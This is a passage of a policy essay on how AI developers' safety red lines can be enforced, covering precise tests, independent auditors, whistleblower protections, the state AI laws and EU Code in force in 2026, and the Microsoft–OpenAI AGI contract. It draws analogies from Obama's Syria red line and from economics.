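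The following April, the White House told Congress that intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. It asked for more facts. In June it said it was highly confident of this, estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and promised more support for the rebels. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. Ten days later, Obama announced that he favored airstrikes but would ask Congress first. On 4 September he said the world had set the red line, rather than him, because most countries had signed a treaty against chemical weapons.

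Neither house of Congress held a final vote. Russia proposed that Syria give up its stockpile instead, and international inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of the roughly 1,300 tons that Syria declared. Syria had not given up everything, and in 2017 its forces killed dozens of people with sarin.

Obama's defenders argue that the agreement removed more chemical weapons than airstrikes could have, and that Syria accepted it only because he had threatened force. His critics reply that everyone had understood the red line to mean a military response. Both arguments are reasonable because Obama had never specified the response.

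The episode also shows how little an independent investigator can do with a narrow mandate. UN inspectors confirmed that someone had used sarin in Ghouta, but they had no authority to determine who had.

Audience costs gave Obama little reason to strike Syria in September 2013, since polls that month found that most Americans opposed a strike. Such costs restrain a leader only if the audience wants the promise kept. Many of an AI developer's customers and investors would rather have the new model than see the developer keep a promise to pause, so embarrassment may restrain the developer least when a pause would be most expensive.

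### Precise tests and change logs

A precise test would have removed some of the doubt about Obama's line. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes such a test for hacking. A model reaches the threshold if it can succeed half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer must have security that would stop most people from stealing its weights. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities.

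Defining a red line in advance as a score on a set of challenges prevents a developer from deciding afterwards that "dangerous" meant something else. But the developer can still choose the challenges and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. If a model solves 45% of one set and 55% of another, the choice of set determines whether it crosses a 50% threshold. An outside group could prevent the developer from picking a favorable set by choosing the challenges itself and keeping them secret until the test. METR also warns that the safeguards in its template may not be sufficient.

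A change log makes it harder to edit a threshold secretly, just as a trial registry makes it harder to switch outcomes, but in both cases somebody has to compare the versions. A change log does little against a developer that openly lowers its standards, or one that keeps the text but interprets it differently, as OpenAI did with its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Outside evaluators and adjudicators

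An outside evaluator can stop a developer from running a weak test or hiding a bad result, provided the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment on auditor independence at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, although the true readings were typically higher.

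For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. AI evaluations are much harder to repeat than pollution readings, so auditors chosen by developers may have even more room to be lenient.

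Even an honest evaluator only supplies the evidence, so someone else has to decide whether it meets the threshold. Gallagher notes that when OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and critics disagreed, no independent body existed to settle the question before the model's release. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

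The institute also gives an example of a company judging whether its own red line had been crossed. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Reporters later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the model, but maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. That may be a correct reading of the line, but an independent adjudicator would have wanted to know what the model did before accepting it.

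Gallagher suggests copying financial accounting in the United States, where a nonprofit board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They would have governments set the goals and license competing private bodies to work out how to meet them. Either arrangement would stop developers from writing the rules that auditors apply to them. But if developers could choose among the private bodies, those bodies might compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors apparently did.

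### Employees who notice a breach

An employee may know that managers rejected an awkward test result or pressed colleagues to change their answers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects some of these employees. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which bars developers from punishing covered employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that a report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company and send them monthly updates.

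The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who sees a breach would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Outside contractors may run some of the tests, but lawmakers removed contractors from the new protections late in the process, according to a California Legislature analysis.

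Whistleblower protection works best against a secret breach. If a developer openly raises its threshold from 10% to 20% and complies with the new version, an employee who thinks this is reckless has no violation to report. The employee would instead have to show a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, which is much harder when the dispute is about where the danger begins.

### What was in force in December 2026

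| Rules | What a developer must do after changing its framework | Who enforces them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days | Attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Post material changes and an explanation within 30 days | Attorney general and financial services department | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
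| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish material updates within 30 days | Attorney general | Some duties start in January 2027, most in January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Add a change log that describes how and why the framework changed | European Commission, through the AI Act | Voluntary; the Commission has had powers to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |

All three state laws place their main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year. Under SB 53, such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk and its safeguards. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it lets the developer set the thresholds.

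This makes breaking a written promise illegal but does much less to stop a company from replacing it. The 30 days run from the change, so a developer could apparently loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. The law doesn't require the reasons to be good. It also doesn't define a "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so developers can dispute whether they have to announce a change.

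A developer can also choose which promises become legally binding. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher calls the framework much thinner because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could therefore weaken the voluntary policy two months later without changing the document it had to follow by law.

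SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy might break this rule. But it would be hard to punish a company for a debatable interpretation, such as OpenAI's reading of "ambiguous" wording.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which lawmakers cut from $10 million. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the main duties cover, and 0.005% for a company earning $20 billion a year. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably do more damage than the fine.

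New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. New York's most useful addition may be a regulator that can write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial services department received broad rulemaking authority, which it might use to clarify which changes count as material. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *New York S 8828*, adds that large developers will need a current disclosure statement to develop or run a frontier model in the state.

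Illinois requires independent audits, which California's SB 53 does not. Under the Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, large developers must hire independent auditors every year from 2028 to check whether they follow their frameworks. The state will receive the full reports and the public will see redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and compliance begins in 2027. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law left them out.

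TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Gallagher worries instead that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow. Both problems come from letting developers write the standard. Auditors have to guess what a vague framework requires, and they will approve a company that follows a weak one. The developers will also choose their auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did.

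The EU's Code of Practice does more to control when a developer writes a threshold. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier their models have reached so far, which gives the public or the regulator a forecast to compare with events. A developer that follows the Code therefore can't wait for a test result before setting the next line. But the developer still chooses the tiers and can revise them, and it could set the next one so high that no model will reach it for years.

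Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The AI Act, the law behind the Code, is binding, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's penalty for one violation.

Congress could still override the state laws. President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in December 2025, but Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed a statute against them. The original version of one bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting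 it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of AI that helps build new AI, though her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes. California also proposed new safety standards and ongoing oversight on 18 November, but only as recommendations, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

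On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes its main promises as internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives as favoring self-regulation over government oversight.

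The auditor and the committee could help if they can see test results and object before a release. But a company that fires its auditor or ignores the committee faces only criticism. Under the Illinois law, the attorney general can take action against a company that skips its audit. The accord's one advantage over that law is that companies can act on it immediately instead of waiting until 2028.

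Earlier that month, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators might see a failed test, or a draft of a new threshold before the final version is public. An annual auditor could easily miss both. The evaluators would be much less useful if they needed the company's permission to publish. A company could strengthen its pledge by giving them the right to publish a dissent on the day of a release and by promising not to end their contract over what they publish.

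### When Microsoft and OpenAI put AGI in a contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI's technology license to Microsoft excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had achieved it. The board was to use the definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

*Wired* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI and Microsoft had added a second test in 2023, called "sufficient AGI", based on how much profit a system could generate. Microsoft had to approve any claim that OpenAI had met it. *The Information* had earlier reported the amount as about $100 billion. The two tests could easily give different results. A system could outperform most workers but earn little because competitors sold similar ones, while a very popular product could earn $100 billion without being AGI.

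OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI early, because Microsoft would then lose rights to OpenAI's technology, and Microsoft could gain from denying that AGI had been reached. Each company therefore had a reason to watch how the other interpreted the contract. Under a safety framework, by contrast, a developer decides whether its own model is dangerous, and nobody with a comparable financial interest is there to argue that it is.

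OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the contract in October 2025 to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. This took the final decision away from OpenAI, but the new terms also made less depend on it. Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

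In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of what its technology achieves, and Microsoft's license through 2032 is no longer exclusive. The main commercial terms therefore depend on dates. When Greg Brockman suggested that September that people might later say AGI arrived around then, his remark could no longer affect those payments.

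The contract stopped either company from changing the threshold alone, but they could still change it together. They had good reason to, because a date is much easier to verify than AGI. But OpenAI had also presented the exclusion of AGI as a way to protect its mission of benefiting humanity, and the public took no part in the negotiations. A contract would protect a safety threshold better if the other party wanted the threshold to stay in place. For example, a developer could deposit $1 billion with an independent foundation that would keep the money if an outside panel found a breach.

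### Should early thresholds be hard to change?

Supporters of rigid lines argue that a developer will nearly always find a reason to loosen a threshold when keeping it becomes expensive. Supporters of flexible lines reply that the first thresholds were guesses, and that a company shouldn't have to delay a harmless product because of a bad guess. Anthropic's original line at self-replication may have been a bad guess, since the company later decided that the ability didn't require the stronger safeguards.

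The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports laws that require transparency, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes, similarly thinks SB 53 is better for not prescribing standards. Gallagher accepts that lawmakers shouldn't write the technical rules but thinks the AI companies' record shows that the companies shouldn't write them alone.

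Whether developers should be able to change a threshold depends largely on how often early thresholds are wrong and how honestly developers revise them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a threshold is too strict. A developer that can never change it would delay a harmless model 30% of the time. A developer that can change it would avoid those delays, but if it also wrongly loosened half of the good thresholds, it would release a dangerous model 35% of the time. If 80% of thresholds were too strict, fixed thresholds would cause needless delays 80% of the time, while changeable ones would lead to a dangerous release only 10% of the time. Even then, fixed thresholds might be better, because a dangerous release could do far more harm than a needless delay.

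Economists have looked for a compromise between commitment and flexibility. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann showed that a government may do best by giving control of inflation to an independent central banker whom it can overrule, but with a penalty for doing so. The government will then overrule the banker only in serious situations. A developer could apply this idea by giving 90 days' public notice before it loosens a threshold, while remaining free to tighten one immediately. The delay would keep it from loosening a threshold to allow a launch the next week, but a change made for a good reason should still be justified after 90 days.

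Requiring notice before a red line changes seems better than either a permanent line or one that a company can loosen overnight. It would sometimes delay a harmless model, and a developer could delete the notice rule from its own policy. A legislature could prevent that by making the notice mandatory. SB 53 already requires developers to explain a change within 30 days after making it, so lawmakers would mainly need to move the deadline to before the change takes effect.

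### Do ignored lines do more harm than good?

Some people who worry about AI risk now think campaigners should stop drawing lines that nobody will enforce. Each time a developer crosses one without consequences, other developers learn they can do the same, and the public gets used to it. If AI helped someone carry out a chemical attack, people might treat it as one more crossed line instead of an emergency.

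Others reply that a line is useful even when someone ignores it, just as the law against murder is useful even though people still commit murder. Having the line makes it easier to show that someone has ignored it. Without version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, readers would have had trouble showing that the company had dropped an unconditional promise to pause.

Political scientists have a similar dispute about whether backing down makes a country's later threats less credible. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War, and concluded that leaders judged a threat mainly by their opponent's current power and interests, paying little attention to whether the opponent had backed down before. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, found instead that countries that had backed down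 were more likely to face new challenges. Syria's government used sarin again after Obama decided not to strike, but this doesn't settle the question, because by 2017 it also had Russian forces fighting on its side and faced a different American president.

Any damage a broken promise does to reputation falls mostly on whoever made it. Anthropic's next promise to pause will be less believable because the company withdrew its last one, but that is useful information for anyone deciding whether to trust it. Campaigners risk more when they announce on weak evidence that AI has crossed a line, as with the disputed claims about self-replication, because people may then ignore a later warning that is better supported. Campaigners could reduce this risk by drawing fewer lines and specifying who must respond to each one and how.

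Lawmakers can also build on unenforced promises to write enforceable ones. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. It then required large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, which it could do partly because the companies already claimed to be doing so.
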